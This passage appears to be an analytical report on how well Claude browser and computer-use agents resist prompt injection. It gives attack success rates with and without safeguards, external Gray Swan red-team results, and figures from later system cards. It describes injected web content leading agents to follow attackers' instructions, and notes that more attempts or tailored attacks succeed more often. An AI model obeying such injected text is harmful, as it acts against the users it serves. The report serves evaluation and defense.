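Anthropic described its training for browser agents when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. During training, Anthropic shows Claude injections in simulated web content and uses RL to reward it for identifying them and refusing to follow them. Separate classifiers scan untrusted content for injections, and human researchers look for new attacks. Anthropic says the researchers consistently find creative attacks better than automated systems do. This is compatible with OpenAI's comparison, which counted successes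 in fixed scenarios and didn't measure originality.

Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combines known injection techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The rates below are shares of individual attacks, so they don't show how many environments the attacker eventually broke.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
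| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These results are unusually informative because they separate the effect of the model from the effect of its safeguards. The improved safeguards cut every model's rate by at least three quarters, while replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut the rate without safeguards by about two fifths. If Anthropic had published only the rates for the first and last versions of the product, 10.7% and 1.4%, readers might have credited the model's training with an improvement that came mostly from the safeguards. The difference between the models can't be attributed to the injection training alone, because Opus 4.5 is also a different and more capable model.

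An outside test by the security firm Gray Swan gave higher rates. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some cases were much harder to break than others.

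The type of task can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

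Later models did much better. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports that attacks on an updated Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Computer use was the weakest area, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic has since released a successor, introduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

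The Gray Swan attacks are relevant to real injections because they came from people in public competitions. The attack set is static: Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because people tailored their attacks to the targets, which tend to score worse. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is therefore a rate for attacks written against other models, and someone who could test and revise injections on Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often.

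This test ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but its results still come from two models. Anthropic's general misuse classifiers were active and sent 23% of all runs, including about half of the coding runs, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This probably didn't distort the result much, since attacks succeeded in one of Opus 4.8's 1,653 runs and four of Fable 5.1's 5,471.

Changes to the benchmark had a larger effect. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 and 2.8% on Fable 5. By September, with nine scenarios and 670 attacks added, the same models' rates were 4.8% and 6.5%.
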